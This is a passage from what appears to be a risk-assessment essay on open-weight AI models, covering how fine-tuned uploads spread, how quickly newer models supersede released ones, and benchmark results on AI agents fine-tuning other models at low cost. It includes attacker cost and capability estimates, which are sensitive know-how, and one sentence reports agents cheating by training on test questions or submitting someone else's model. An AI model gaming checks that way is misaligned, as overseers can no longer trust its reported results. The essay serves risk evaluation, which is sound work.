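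These counts overstate the variety of models that people use. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) concludes that a handful of models dominate and most get little use. But a few popular uploads are enough to spread a dangerous skill. People also build on each other's changes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original, and METR's start-up example needs only two such rounds.

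Still, nearly all this evidence concerns changes that cost a few dollars. Someone who has spent $1 million training a model in a dangerous skill may prefer to keep the model private or sell access to it. The figures on stripped models show how fast an uploaded model would spread, but not how likely anyone is to upload an expensive one.

### When better models replace the released one

The weights stay available indefinitely, but attackers lose interest in a model once they can download a stronger one. The Financial Times report says that open models have historically narrowed the gap with leading closed models within six to twelve months. A group planning two years of training on today's open model might do better to wait and start from next year's.

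By 2026, for example, attackers could download GLM-5.3 instead of fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. GLM-5.3 appears to be better at hacking without further training than gpt-oss-120b was after malicious fine-tuning. If OpenAI had simulated many years of cyber training on gpt-oss-120b, it would therefore probably have learned little about the attacks people would attempt.

An evaluator needs to allow for falling costs only for as long as the model stays relevant. If costs halve every year, a test that covers an attacker with $1 million needs a budget of $4 million for a model that stays relevant for two years, $2 million for one year, and $1.4 million for six months.

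*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that a developer who keeps a model's weights private delays attackers for less time when others release adequate substitutes. The paper also warns that fewer people can use published weights than publication suggests, because many lack the memory or skill to run a large model. It recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when people can use it online, when they can download the weights, and when a particular kind of user can run it. Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model.

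So a model's useful life differs between attackers. Kimi K3, for example, is far too large to replace gpt-oss-120b for someone with a single GPU. A newer model may also be worse for an attacker's purpose if its developer filtered out the relevant training data, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An evaluator should ask when attackers will have a model they can run that is at least as good at the dangerous task. That may be much later than the next impressive release.

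### How far AI agents can replace staff

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, could shorten staff time more than any other part of the schedule. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can fine-tune other models. Each agent received a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access, and 10 hours on one H100, but no starter code, training data, or human help. The full test combines four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks, and its average gives more weight to benchmarks where official fine-tuning adds less.

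In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a Gemma model on 203,000 examples, ran into a time limit after almost six hours, and switched to a smaller dataset. It finished after 9 hours and 20 minutes, having raised the model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. Claude's usage cost $4.62, and the GPU cost at most about $30.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results on the same test. Its system uses several copies of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with a library of over 300 research papers, and changes one part of the training at a time.

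| Model or agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5 |
| Base models shown examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in a standard agent program | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 |
| Developers' own fine-tuned versions | 51.1 |

Over about eight months, the best agents went from closing 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions to closing 72%. Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks because the base models often failed just by answering in the wrong format. On GPQA, *TrainExplorer* reached 31.8%, compared with 25% for guessing and 36.2% for the developers' versions.

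Agents are best at training models for narrow tasks, which is what many attackers need. Rank and colleagues found that one agent trained a Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for general usefulness, while the agent only had to improve one score. Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or submitting someone else's finished model.

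Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, tested what agents could do with more time and hardware than 10 hours and one GPU. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and asked them to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After 104 hours, the model's average score on six tests had risen from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored about the same, at 66.5, and the two also tied on a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about. The best known result for the same model is 80.5, from Alibaba's best reasoning version.

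The effort used 3,086 GPU-hours and cost about $11,800, including failed experiments. Of that, $1,074 paid for the agents, which spent 15 hours reasoning in total and 87% of their time waiting for training and tests to finish. The score passed 60 after about $2,400 had been spent, and the last six points cost around $8,000 more.

For an attacker with a similar set-up, adding staff would hardly shorten the campaign, because GPU time limits how fast it can go. But people had built the software that ran the experiments and improved it after earlier attempts, and Zhou and colleagues did not include that work in the cost. An attacker without such software would probably need more staff time or get worse results.

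Agents are better at carrying out a plan than at finding a new one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts and found that agents reliably completed the training process and improved on the base model. In *TrainExplorer*, an ordinary agent changed its basic strategy only 9.5% of the time, versus 37.5% for the new system. The four agents in *Athanor* all chose the same public dataset within an hour and rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

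Larger models and less familiar tasks may expose more failures. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) tested four leading agents on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The main failure they describe is a run where every sign looks healthy but the finished model is no better than the original. An attacker who can't judge the result might not notice the failure.

These experiments weaken the assumption that an attacker needs an experienced machine-learning team, particularly for supervised fine-tuning on a small model. The provider of a closed agent may detect and block harmful training, but the results with GLM-5.2 show that attackers could use an agent whose provider cannot do this. The agents in all these tests could measure their progress with ready-made benchmarks. But for laboratory work in biology, an attacker would still need people to judge whether the model's advice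 is any good, which could take months even if the training takes days.
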